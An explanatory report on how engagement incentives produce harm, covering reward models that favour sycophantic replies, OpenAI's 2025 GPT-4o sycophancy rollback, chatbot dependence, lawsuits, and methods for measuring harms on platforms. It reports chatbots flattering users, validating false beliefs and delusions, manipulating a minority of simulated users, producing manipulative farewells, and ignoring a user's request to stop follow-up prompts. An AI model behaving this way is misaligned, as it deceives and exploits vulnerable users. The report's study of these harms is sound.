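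The average score can be misleading when training strongly favors high-scoring replies. Suppose corrections still score 0.5, but 5% of agreeing replies are so charming that they score 3, while the other 95% score 0. Agreeing replies then average only 0.15. Training with a β of 0.5 reduces agreement from 20% to 19%, but a β of 2 raises it to 66% because the few charming replies become much more common.

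The reward model's bias comes from the people who compare the replies. If the model can reproduce their choices accurately, it scores agreeing replies higher on average than correcting ones exactly when the log-odds of people preferring an agreeing reply to a correcting one are positive on average. To check how often reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question that contained a user's mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

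They then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the chosen one more sycophantic on the questions that tilted towards agreement and more truthful on the rest. Preference training can therefore reduce flattery as well as increase it, depending on what the raters reward.

In theory, a firm can cancel the effect by subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. In the first example, a penalty of 0.5 would hold agreement at 20%. But the firm would need a reliable way to recognise such replies, and the team did not test the penalty in a full training run.

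Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message rates the reply, since someone who holds a false belief may mark down a correction. A thumbs-up button collects this kind of rating.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

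Most of the evidence before the launch was favourable. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Four employees told the *New York Times* that users in the test were also more likely to come back to this version each day (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*).

Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the *Times* that the team had reported that the model was too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh these impressions against good metrics, and it decided to rely on the metrics.

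OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised everything, including a proposal for a "soggy cereal cafe". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring a version from late March, which was also flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would lose improvements in maths, science and coding.

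The higher rate of return suggests that flattery may bring people back, but the update contained several other changes that could have had the same effect, and OpenAI has not published the size of the difference. The appeal of flattery may also fade over time. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

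OpenAI's rollback of the update is weak evidence about its motives. A firm that had made an honest mistake might withdraw a version that had done well on return visits, but public ridicule had also given OpenAI a reason not to keep it. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good.

In August of that year, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. It was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Outside experts judged it safer, but some users found it cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again because the company had mitigated the serious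 mental health problems.

OpenAI's managers therefore seem to have believed that reducing validation had lowered engagement somewhat. They may have been wrong about the cause, since GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and says people return because ChatGPT is useful.

### How many people depend on a chatbot?

After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The figures date from 2025 and describe the safer model. They don't show how many of these people ChatGPT had made worse.

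In autumn 2024, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people they had recruited to use ChatGPT daily for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or lonely people may chat more.

Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (*Engagement-Optimized Care*, 2026) interviewed 18 Americans who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and followed some of them for months. Most had started with tasks such as work or homework and gradually moved on to personal matters. One didn't notice the change until wondering, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" Many valued being able to talk at any hour without being judged, and some couldn't afford a therapist. Several worried about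 becoming dependent but kept using the chatbots.

Vecchione and colleagues argue that constant availability, automatic validation and the lack of a natural stopping point deepen this reliance, and that firms build chatbots this way because they optimise for engagement. Their interviews make this plausible. But the study had no comparison group that used a less engaging chatbot, so it can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of having nowhere else to go.

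Some users also want the validation. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 Reddit posts about ChatGPT and about 140,000 comments on them. Many people found the flattery irritating, and roughly 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction. But people coping with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation and said it helped. Reddit users aren't typical, and people can be wrong about what helps them. Still, a firm that removed all of this validation might remove something valuable along with the harm, as researchers may have done when they hid toxic posts that also provided company.

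### When would dependence be profitable?

Each chatbot reply uses computing power, so extra use has a cost as well as a possible benefit. Suppose that a subscriber pays $20 a month and that an hour of chat costs the firm 20 cents:

| | Ordinary subscriber | Dependent subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of chat a month | 10 | 60 |
| Monthly profit | $18 | $8 |
| Months before cancelling | 10 | 30 |
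| Total profit | $180 | $240 |

The dependent subscriber is less profitable each month than the ordinary one, and is worth more overall only because they stay three times as long. If they stayed for less than 22.5 months, the ordinary subscriber would be worth more. If they used the chatbot for 90 hours a month, the firm would make only $60 from them over the 30 months.

A firm that charges a flat fee gains most from users who feel attached enough to renew but don't use the chatbot heavily. Reminders to take a break could even save it money. They may well help users, but they are weak evidence that a subscription firm puts users' welfare ahead of profit.

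Advertising would change the firm's incentive. If an hour of chat brought in 30 cents from ads, the firm would make a profit of 10 cents on every extra hour, and a free user who chatted for 60 hours a month would be worth six times as much as one who chatted for 10. Charging by the message would have a similar effect. A firm that funds its chatbot in either way has much the same incentive as a social network to keep people using it.

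Personal agents, which carry out tasks for the user, could change the business model again. OpenAI was rolling out agents called Dots in October 2026. If a firm took a commission on what its agent bought, its revenue would depend more on users' trust than on how long they spent using the agent. An emotionally attached user might be less likely to check whether the agent had found the best price.

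Engagement can also be valuable before it produces any profit. OpenAI needs billions of dollars from investors, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it has to keep increasing the number of people who use and pay for ChatGPT. A free user who costs more than they bring in can still help the company raise money.

Companion apps can make money from attachment more directly. All five apps that produced manipulative farewells sold premium extras. Steven Adler worked at OpenAI around 2020, when it supplied Replika's language model. He says that when Replika began charging for erotic messages around that time, distressed users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. People who feel that way may find it very hard to refuse to pay. But these accounts don't show how many of them paid, or how much less Replika would have earned if users had been fond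 of their companions but not dependent on them.

### What the lawsuits allege about engagement

In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that the company made ChatGPT act as a friend or even a romantic partner to maximise engagement and subscription revenue, the Miami Herald reported. If that is right, users' dependence on ChatGPT is part of how OpenAI makes money. To prove this, Florida would have to show that the friendly persona leads people to subscribe or renew, since longer chats alone would raise OpenAI's costs.

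Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. They claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous advice (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states use the same lawyers and that the complaints contain long identical passages. The suits are therefore closer to one argument than to eight independent findings.

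OpenAI replied that it has built strong protections for young people, including parental controls and break reminders. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company also said teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. In TikTok's test of its time limit, teenagers averaged over 100 minutes a day, so most teenagers don't use ChatGPT like a video feed. But a troubled minority could still use it far more than the average. If 5% of teenagers chatted for two hours a day and the rest for nine minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

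One private suit concerns the questions and suggestions at the end of ChatGPT's replies. According to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*, a user repeatedly asked ChatGPT to stop adding them, but it kept returning to them. These endings can be helpful, but they can also keep people chatting by promising one more thing. OpenAI could measure how much use depends on them by turning them off for a random group of users.

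Companion apps face similar complaints. State attorneys general have written to AI firms, including Character.AI and Replika, about chatbots that flatter users or encourage unhealthy dependence, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

The public knows little about how much these firms earn from the users who depend on them most. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that New York's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI's records on engagement and retention. If those records include A/B tests of ChatGPT's personality, they could show how many users came back because of the flattery.

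## How can a firm detect and measure such a harm in its own product?

A firm controls its product and records its revenue, so it can run a better removal test than any outside researcher. Suppose that a video app automatically plays one video after another, and staff suspect that this keeps some people up later than they intended. They could test the suspicion in four steps:

1. Name the harm and its path to revenue. Here, autoplay leads to unintended late viewing, which leads to more ads shown.
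2. Choose a measure of harm that does not depend on engagement. Minutes watched after midnight won't do, because some of the people watching then work night shifts or are feeding a baby. The firm could instead ask on how many nights in the past week the app kept people up later than they meant to stay.
3. Remove or reduce the harm for a random group. The firm could switch autoplay off after 11 p.m. for 1% of users.
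4. Record harm and revenue together for months, for everyone originally assigned to each group, including people who quit.

An ordinary A/B test already randomises a change and records engagement. A measure of harm is the part most likely to be missing and the hardest to get right.

### What each instrument can miss

Long holdouts are good at detecting slow effects, such as a habit that takes months to form. But a holdout often covers everything that several teams launched in half a year, so it can't show which feature caused the harm. It can also understate a harm that makes people quit. Suppose a feature gives 1,000 of 10,000 users a lasting sleep problem, and half of them quit. If the firm surveys only current users, 500 out of 9,500 report the problem, or 5.3% instead of 10%.

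Retention is not a safe substitute for a survey. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that users whose feeds rank posts by predicted engagement consistently have much higher long-run retention than users with unranked feeds. They may stay because the ranked feed is better, because it is harder to stop using, or both.

Removing a single feature for randomly chosen users gives a more specific answer than a holdout, but the feature may have been useful as well as harmful. Other users can also affect the result, since a teenager who can't see like counts may still hear about them from friends who can. The firm could avoid this by randomising whole schools or groups of friends, but it would then need more people in the test, because students at the same school tend to resemble each other.

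In a paid deactivation study, the firm pays a random group to stop using the product for a few weeks, then compares their well-being with that of people who kept using it. This measures the effect of the whole product. It cannot show whether a harm earns money, because revenue from people who have stopped falls to zero whatever their reason for using the product. As in the academic studies of quitting, participants' expectations can also affect their answers. The method may be most useful for finding users who feel much better after a break, so that the firm can study them more closely.

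A firm can survey users about regret by asking whether a visit was a good use of their time, or whether they stayed longer than they wanted. Lerman recommends combining such questions with direct measures of well-being, because what people do, what they prefer on reflection and what they value can all differ. If the question appears at random visits, someone who opens the app twenty times a day is ten times as likely to see it as someone who opens it twice. People who are asked during a visit may also not regret it until the next morning.

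Satisfaction surveys are more common than direct measures of harm, but they can miss it. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes large-scale surveys about whether short videos match users' interests, which Facebook uses to improve its recommendations. These surveys can correct a feed that recommends videos people click on but don't find interesting. However, someone can find every video interesting and still regret the hour spent watching. Once a firm trains its ranking on survey answers, the ranking may also learn to improve those answers without serving users better, so the firm needs some questions that it never uses for training.

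User reports can reveal a problem nobody thought to ask about, but they are a poor measure of how common it is. Thorn, a child-protection organisation, finds that fear and shame still keep young people from telling anyone about harm online, and that preteens have become less likely to disclose an online sexual interaction. The number of reports also depends on the reporting tool. If a firm makes the button easier to find, reports may rise even as the harm falls. Reports also miss problems such as being unable to stop scrolling, where there is no particular post to report.

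### Asking people about bad experiences

Instagram's well-being team, where Arturo Béjar worked as a consultant, tried to measure harms that reports and rule enforcement missed. In the summer of 2021, Instagram ran a survey called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). Almost 240,000 users took part, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a summary by the campaign group CCDH. The researchers' slides later became public as a court exhibit (Meta, 2024).

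The survey covered 22 issues, and each respondent answered questions about five of them, chosen at random. They said whether each one had happened to them in the last seven days, longer ago or never. Those who reported any recent experiences answered further questions about one of those experiences, including where it happened, how they felt and what they did next.

Béjar reports in *How To Reduce the Sexual Solicitation of Teens on Instagram* that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. In the same age group, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves that week because of other people's posts.

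Meta's usual statistics had suggested much less harm. These "prevalence" figures estimate how much of the content people view breaks the company's rules. The two kinds of figure can both be right. Suppose that one view in 10,000 is harmful and that a user sees 200 posts a day, or 1,400 a week. The chance of seeing at least one harmful post in a week is then:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,400 ≈ 13%

A rate of 0.01% per view sounds negligible, unlike a rate of 13% of users per week. Prevalence figures for posts would also miss private messages, where 68.6% of people who reported recent unwanted advances had received them.

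The survey also has weaknesses. Its 22 issues included seeing too many ads and having the app freeze, so the 51.6% of respondents who had recently experienced at least one of their five issues is not a rate of serious harm. Meta spokesman Andy Stone pointed out that the survey did not precisely define unwanted advances. *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), a *Wall Street Journal* story reposted by Afriday News, includes his reply and reports that Meta had revised the first figures down after a reassessment. The age breakdown covers only the 67.5% of respondents who finished the survey.

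BEEF had an advantage over an ordinary opinion poll because Instagram also put many of the same questions to a well-being holdout, a random group that had not received six months of changes by the teams working on such problems. People who had received the changes reported seeing less disturbing violence and having less trouble posting than the holdout did, but more concerns about privacy. The slides list no other significant differences.

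That comparison tested Instagram's safety work. To find out whether the features that raise engagement cause harm, Instagram would have needed to ask the same questions of users without those features.

After a bad experience, respondents most often blocked or muted the account, and next most often closed Instagram. Contact from a fake account discouraged posting less than any other issue, yet 22.6% of those who experienced it said it had put them off posting at least somewhat. Many bad experiences may therefore reduce engagement, and with it revenue, which would make them side effects. But someone who closes the app after an insult may open it more often the next day to see who has replied. Researchers planned to break the results down by sessions and time spent, though only a randomised change could show whether bad experiences raise or lower engagement.

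### Reading the results together

The firm should decide before the test how large a change in each number would matter. It should call revenue "steady" only if the test was precise enough to rule out a loss that large. Finding no statistically significant loss is not enough.

| Harm | Revenue | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Harm as mechanism, unless the change also removed something users valued | Check what else users lost, then work out the cost of the fix |
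| Falls | Steady | The harm was a side effect, or something harmless replaced the lost revenue | Keep the change |
| Falls | Rises | The harm was costing the firm money, or the change improved the product in another way | Keep the change |
| Steady | Falls | The feature earned money in some other way, or the survey missed the harm | Try a second measure of harm before restoring the feature |
| Steady | Steady | The feature has little effect on either | Look for another cause |
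| Rises | Any | The change did damage of its own | Reverse it and find out why |

The last row can happen even with a well-meant change, as when people who no longer saw toxic posts became lonelier.

The first row is the hardest to interpret. In the video app, suppose that switching autoplay off after 11 p.m. reduces both unintended late nights and revenue. Several further tests can help to show whether the firm removed a temptation, a convenience or both:

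- Switch autoplay off in the afternoon for another random group. They lose the same convenience but are unlikely to lose sleep over it. If viewing falls by 3% in the afternoon and 10% at night, convenience probably explains only part of the night-time fall.
- Reduce late viewing in a different way, such as a reminder at a bedtime the user has chosen. If both changes cut late nights and revenue in similar proportions, the harm is the likeliest common cause.
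- Before the test, use a survey to identify people who often stay up later than they intend. If nearly all the lost revenue comes from them, that points to the harm. If everyone watches a little less, it points to convenience.
- Let people try both versions for a few weeks, then ask them in the daytime which they want for the following month. Asking at 1 a.m. would mostly measure the temptation.

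None of these tests is decisive alone. People who overuse an app may also be the ones who most enjoy autoplay, and tired people may find an extra tap more annoying than they would in the afternoon. If all four tests support the same conclusion, though, the firm has little reason to doubt it.

### Why an average can hide a serious harm

A harm may affect very few people. One chatbot, for example, learned in training to manipulate only the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it. Suppose a feature lowers the well-being of 2% of users by one standard deviation and leaves everyone else unaffected. An affected user who started at the 50th percentile would drop to about the 16th, but the average across all users would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations.

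The usual formula for the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7/d²

Here d is the difference between the group averages, in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d, known as its power. If d is 0.02, the firm needs about 39,000 people per group.

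If the firm can identify the vulnerable people beforehand, it can compare them directly between groups. The difference is then a full standard deviation, and about 16 vulnerable people per group are enough to detect it. Since they are 2% of users, the firm would find 16 of them among about 800 users.

| Whom the firm compares | Difference (d) | People compared per group | Users to screen per group |
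|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.02 | 39,000 | 39,000 |
| Only the vulnerable 2% | 1 | 16 | 800 |
| A flagged 4%, half of whom are vulnerable | 0.5 | 63 | 1,600 |

The last row shows that the firm doesn't need to identify people perfectly. But it must flag them using information from before the test. If it waits until the end and looks for users who are doing badly, it will find some in both groups whether or not the feature harmed anyone.

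A real test should include more than 16 people, because a few unusual answers could strongly affect the result of such a small comparison. Measuring everyone before and after the change also helps. If earlier scores correlate at 0.7 with later ones, adjusting for them cuts the required sample from 39,000 to about 20,000.

Large platforms have enough users for either approach. If 5% of people answer a survey, a firm needs to invite 780,000 per group to get 39,000 answers, which is feasible for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Outside researchers can rarely invite that many people. With two groups of 371, the size of the 2022 experiment that hid toxic posts, a simple comparison can reliably detect only average differences of about 0.2 standard deviations or more, ten times the difference in this example.

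Instagram's researchers also needed a large sample for BEEF, a survey they designed to detect differences of one percentage point. Detecting a fall from 13% to 12% takes about 17,000 answers per group. Each respondent got only five of the 22 questions, so if every question were equally likely to come up, the survey would need about 75,000 respondents per group. Its actual sample of almost 240,000 people was therefore not excessive.

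Sometimes even an enormous sample won't reveal the harm. If the feature also makes 20% of users happier by 0.1 standard deviations, their gain cancels the loss to the vulnerable 2%, and the average doesn't change. The firm has to look at how the effects are distributed, particularly among people it had reason to worry about.

### The price of correction

When removing a harm costs revenue, the firm can compare possible fixes by working out the price of correction:

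price of correction = revenue lost / harm avoided

Suppose that the video app has 10 million users, and the firm counts harm as the number of people who regularly lose sleep because of the app. Tests of four changes, each made on its own, give these results:

| Change | Revenue lost per year | People spared | Price per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notifications after midnight | $0 | 30,000 | $0 |
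| Autoplay off after 11 p.m. | $600,000 | 60,000 | $10 |
| Feed ends after one hour | $12 million | 80,000 | $150 |
| No videos after midnight | $30 million | 100,000 | $300 |

If the firm still sends notifications after midnight, it can't blame the need for revenue. If it also refuses to switch off autoplay, it is choosing to keep $10 a year rather than spare someone regular loss of sleep. Its managers might be able to defend rejecting the $300 change, especially if many users enjoy watching late at night, but that defence would be much weaker for the $10 change.

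The price per person changes as the firm adopts more fixes, because some of them help the same people. Once autoplay is off, ending the feed after an hour might spare only another 20,000 people and cost another $10 million, which is $500 per person rather than $150.

These estimates can be very uncertain. If the autoplay test shows only that the change spares between 20,000 and 100,000 people, the price lies between $6 and $30 per person. The firm should therefore report the revenue loss and the harm avoided separately, along with their ratio. It should also count any benefit that users lose, since a change that costs the firm little can still annoy users.

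A limit on lost revenue is a poor substitute for this calculation. If managers forbid any change that costs over $500,000, they reject the autoplay fix at $10 per person but allow a change that loses $400,000 and spares 100 people, at $4,000 each. Meta's internal limit on the revenue its scam-ad team could cost the company had this flaw, because it didn't depend on how much fraud each action would prevent.

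The companies' records already include at least one fix with almost no loss to the business, since Facebook lost no user activity when it stopped giving weight to the angry reaction. For other harms, the benefit to users has not been established. The experiment that hid toxic posts implied a loss of revenue for Facebook but did not find that users felt better, so nobody can yet calculate how much revenue the company would lose for each reader spared harm.

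### Why a firm might prefer not to know

A firm that measures a harm creates evidence that opponents can use in court. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that the states suing Meta relied heavily on the company's own research and communications. According to Bloomberg Government, plaintiffs' lawyers showed a court documents from Snap that linked "streaks", which count the consecutive days two users exchange messages, to compulsive use.

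Lawyers may therefore advise against research that could help fix a product. In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C. ordered Meta to give the District's lawyers four documents from 2022 and 2023 in which Meta's researchers discussed legal advice. According to the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, two described advice to remove findings about teenagers' developmental vulnerability because government investigators could use them. Another concerned efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the risk from lawsuits.

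Conversations with lawyers are normally confidential. The judge applied an exception for advice that furthers a crime, fraud or similar misconduct, but she found only probable cause and said she was not being asked to decide whether Meta had done any of these things. Meta replied that the discussions were "routine, appropriate", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

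Courts have disagreed about the crime-fraud exception. In January 2026, a federal judge in California held that it did not cover certain Meta documents about the company's research on young users, according to *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had urged the D.C. Court of Appeals to reverse the Washington order, reports that the court declined to overturn it in July, but only because it saw no "clear and indisputable" error. The rulings do not settle whether Meta did wrong, but the researchers' messages show that the fear of lawsuits reached the people designing the studies.

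Staff also have personal reasons not to look for harm. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, finds that firms often tie employees' performance measures closely to engagement. A product manager measured this way gains nothing from a study that might lead the firm to cancel a successful launch.

The same problem can affect people who work on safety. Afriday News reported that Béjar and a colleague said BEEF met resistance from managers who had built their careers on improving prevalence statistics. A new measure that made the harm look much larger would have made their progress look smaller. Stone called it "absurd" to suggest that the two approaches conflicted, and said Meta acts on both.

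### Making the measurement harder to avoid

A firm can pre-register a study by recording its measure of harm, its analysis and the result that would lead it to act before the study begins, preferably with someone outside the company. This makes it harder to change the standard afterwards. The choice of measure can matter a great deal. In the experiment that hid toxic posts, engagement fell much less on the team's registered index than on a broader, unregistered one.

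Pre-registration would also have helped settle the dispute over Project Mercury, the deactivation study that Meta stopped after its pilot. If Meta had recorded in advance what would make the pilot a failure, outsiders could have checked whether the objection came before or after the unwelcome result. But a firm can avoid bad news by not registering a study, and academic practice offers little evidence about whether registration would make a company act on its findings.

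Outside researchers have less to lose from an unwelcome result than the firm does. However, Carroll and colleagues point out that outsiders generally need the platform's permission to monitor a live recommender, and that firms rarely grant it because the findings could damage their reputation. Researchers can use browser extensions without that permission, but extensions cannot measure a firm's revenue and reach few phone users.

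According to Meta (2026), its August 2026 settlement with American states provides for an independent research foundation that will receive data from users who consent, and an outside auditor who will check Meta's compliance every year for five years. The foundation could study well-being without asking Meta's product teams for approval, but users who agree to share their data may differ from those who don't.

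According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), the auditor will have access to raw data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but it doesn't have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, expects the reports to stay confidential, which would keep parents from seeing the figures.

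A compliance audit can also miss the harm itself, because Meta could apply every required time limit correctly while teenagers remained just as distressed. Béjar objects that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm", and wants someone independent to measure what young people experience. He prefers its age-checking rules because they include numerical goals and outside testing. In an interview with the Associated Press, republished as Fortune's *You only get like two hours of alcohol or two hours* (2026), he said Meta should be judged "on effectiveness, not effort". An annual survey like BEEF, run by the auditor with a random holdout, would come close to that standard.

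Protected reporting lines would let staff take a finding to a board committee or a regulator without risking their jobs. The main argument for them is what happened without them. Instagram ran BEEF in mid-2021, but the public learned of the 13% figure only in November 2023, when Béjar disclosed it shortly before he testified to the Senate (The Record, *Meta whistleblower testimony adds fuel to push for online kids safety bill*). Courts provide some protection after the fact. In December 2025, a federal judge refused to stop a former Meta researcher from revealing, in a deposition, information that the company considered privileged (Eslinger, 2025, *Meta Can't Block 'Disgruntled' Researcher's Depo Responses*).

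A reporting line works only if someone has already measured the harm, so it would do little at a firm whose lawyers had persuaded its researchers not to measure it. Regular surveys that the firm cannot cancel would address that problem more directly, because no manager would have to choose between measuring the harm and protecting the company.

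## What can a firm change, and what does it cost?

A firm that has found a profitable harm in its product can limit how long people use it, change the feature responsible, change what the ranking rewards, change what it trains the algorithm to do, or change how it earns money. Each option is closer to the source of the incentive than the one before. Under a daily limit, the firm still has an incentive to make the permitted time compulsive. If it earned nothing extra from long sessions, it would have much less reason to lengthen them.

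### Limits, defaults and notifications

How much a time limit reduces use depends mostly on whether users can dismiss it. TikTok's 60-minute prompt, which users could dismiss, cut teenagers' use by only 1.4%. Under a hard 60-minute limit, a teenager who watched for the average 108.5 minutes every day would lose 45% of that time. This would include some minutes the teenager wanted, because the limit applies to all use alike.

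Changing a feature can be more precise, since a firm can switch off autoplay only at night. A setting's default matters more than whether the setting exists. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 people from seven large platforms and several research institutions, together with published and leaked evidence. It cites a 2021 Meta document on hiding like counts, which found that 0.72% of users switched the option on themselves, while 35% left it on when it was the default.

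In the same figures, 65% of users brought like counts back, so removing them for everyone would have taken away a feature most of them wanted. The benefit is also uncertain. An internal Instagram study found that hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and did not change general well-being, but the discussion paper on Project Daisy reported that teenagers' well-being improved.

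Meta's August 2026 settlement with American states turns autoplay off by default for teenagers and limits notifications at night and during school hours, according to *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026).

Sending fewer notifications can even increase use, though it may take months. A post by Meta's data scientists, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), describes an experiment in which Facebook sent some users only a few notifications. Use fell at first, but the team kept the experiment going for a year because it suspected that more satisfied users would eventually come back more often. Use slowly recovered, and by the end these people were using Facebook more. The team thought this was because people with fewer interruptions opened the app more often on their own.

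A short test would have led Facebook to the wrong decision. If fewer notifications cut visits by 2% at first, and the effect improved steadily to a 1% gain after a year and then stayed there, a two-week test would show a loss of about 2%. Visits would return to normal after eight months, but the firm would not make up for the lost visits until month 18, so a manager reviewed after a year would still show a net loss.

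Instagram used to favour notifications that people were likely to click, but many of those people would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) describes a newer model that estimates how much each notification changes what the user does, and sends those with the largest effect. With this model, Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement.

Meta chose to publish both results, and a firm has little reason to publicise a fix that lost money. The results show that some notifications annoyed people without earning Meta anything in the long run. Removing a notification that brings someone back compulsively for years could cost the firm more.

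### Ranking by signals other than engagement

Ranking by engagement can be good for users. Jonathan Stray, who took part in the workshop and led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, argues in *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Tech Policy Press) that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. The students who would have paid for TikTok to disappear are an exception, since many stayed for fear of missing out. A firm that wants to keep the benefits of a ranked feed can add other signals to its ranking formula.

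Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, a report by a group of academics and people with industry experience, describe three kinds of signal:

- A quality score rates the post itself, whoever is looking at it. It might mark down insults or clickbait.
- A survey asks some users about particular posts, for example whether a post was worth their time. A model then predicts how other users would answer.
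- Bridging favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree with one another.

Suppose one post gets 100 likes from the left and none from the right, and another gets 40 from each side. Ranking by total likes puts the first post ahead, 100 to 80. A simple bridging rule could count only the likes from whichever side gave fewer, which would put the second post ahead, 40 to 0.

A survey signal could correct the earlier ranking of the bicycle-repair guide and the insult to cyclists. With a reply weight of 5, the guide scored 0.25 and the insult 0.29. Suppose that a model predicts a 70% chance that a user would call the guide worth their time, and a 20% chance for the insult. The guide then comes first if the firm gives this prediction a weight above 0.08:

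0.25 + 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.29 + 0.2 × 0.08

Real predictions are much less accurate. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. If the model's predictions for the two posts were only 50% and 40%, the weight would have to exceed 0.4, five times as much. Weak predictions therefore need large weights, which make their errors more damaging.

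Surveys can still help. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used predicted survey answers. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicting how users would answer a "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Meta reports that a newer model, which predicts whether Facebook's short videos match users' interests, also increased engagement and retention.

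But some surveys measure little more than future engagement. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users of a large social platform how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. In a 14-day test, ranking posts partly by the predicted answers improved engagement, retention and content quality. However, someone who can't stop watching a certain kind of video might truthfully answer "very likely", so a firm trying to reduce compulsive use would still need to ask about regret.

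Quality signals provide some of the best evidence that a loss of engagement can be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues collected these cases:

| Ranking change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a holdout after three months |
| YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and added watch time | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |
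| Facebook removed some quality signals for a random group | Posts seen up about 0.4% after a month | Less activity overall after two years |

Facebook's experiment is especially informative because it made the feed worse. The signals with the largest effect demoted clickbait and pages built to show ads. Without them, people used Facebook slightly more for a month, so a team relying on a short test could have concluded that the protections were costing the company money.

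Cunningham argues that platform leaders care mainly about long-run retention and would accept a substantial short-term loss of daily users if someone could show with confidence that retention would eventually improve. Platforms rarely have such proof. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, platforms may run thousands of short tests a year, but most keep no holdout for longer than a quarter. Moehring and colleagues would require holdouts of at least 12 months, with published results and an independent audit.

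Longer tests lower the measured cost of correcting a harm only when the harm eventually drives people away. If compulsion keeps people using an app for years, a longer test will measure a higher cost.

The cost also varies between platforms, so a firm can't assume that a fix will cost it what a similar fix cost a rival. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, most of the alternative rankings reduced time on Facebook and raised it on X. The exception favoured posts expected to appeal to both Democrats and Republicans. It reduced time on X and had no clear effect on Facebook or Reddit. Stray and colleagues think that six months was long enough to capture how users adapt, since users usually take about three months to do so.

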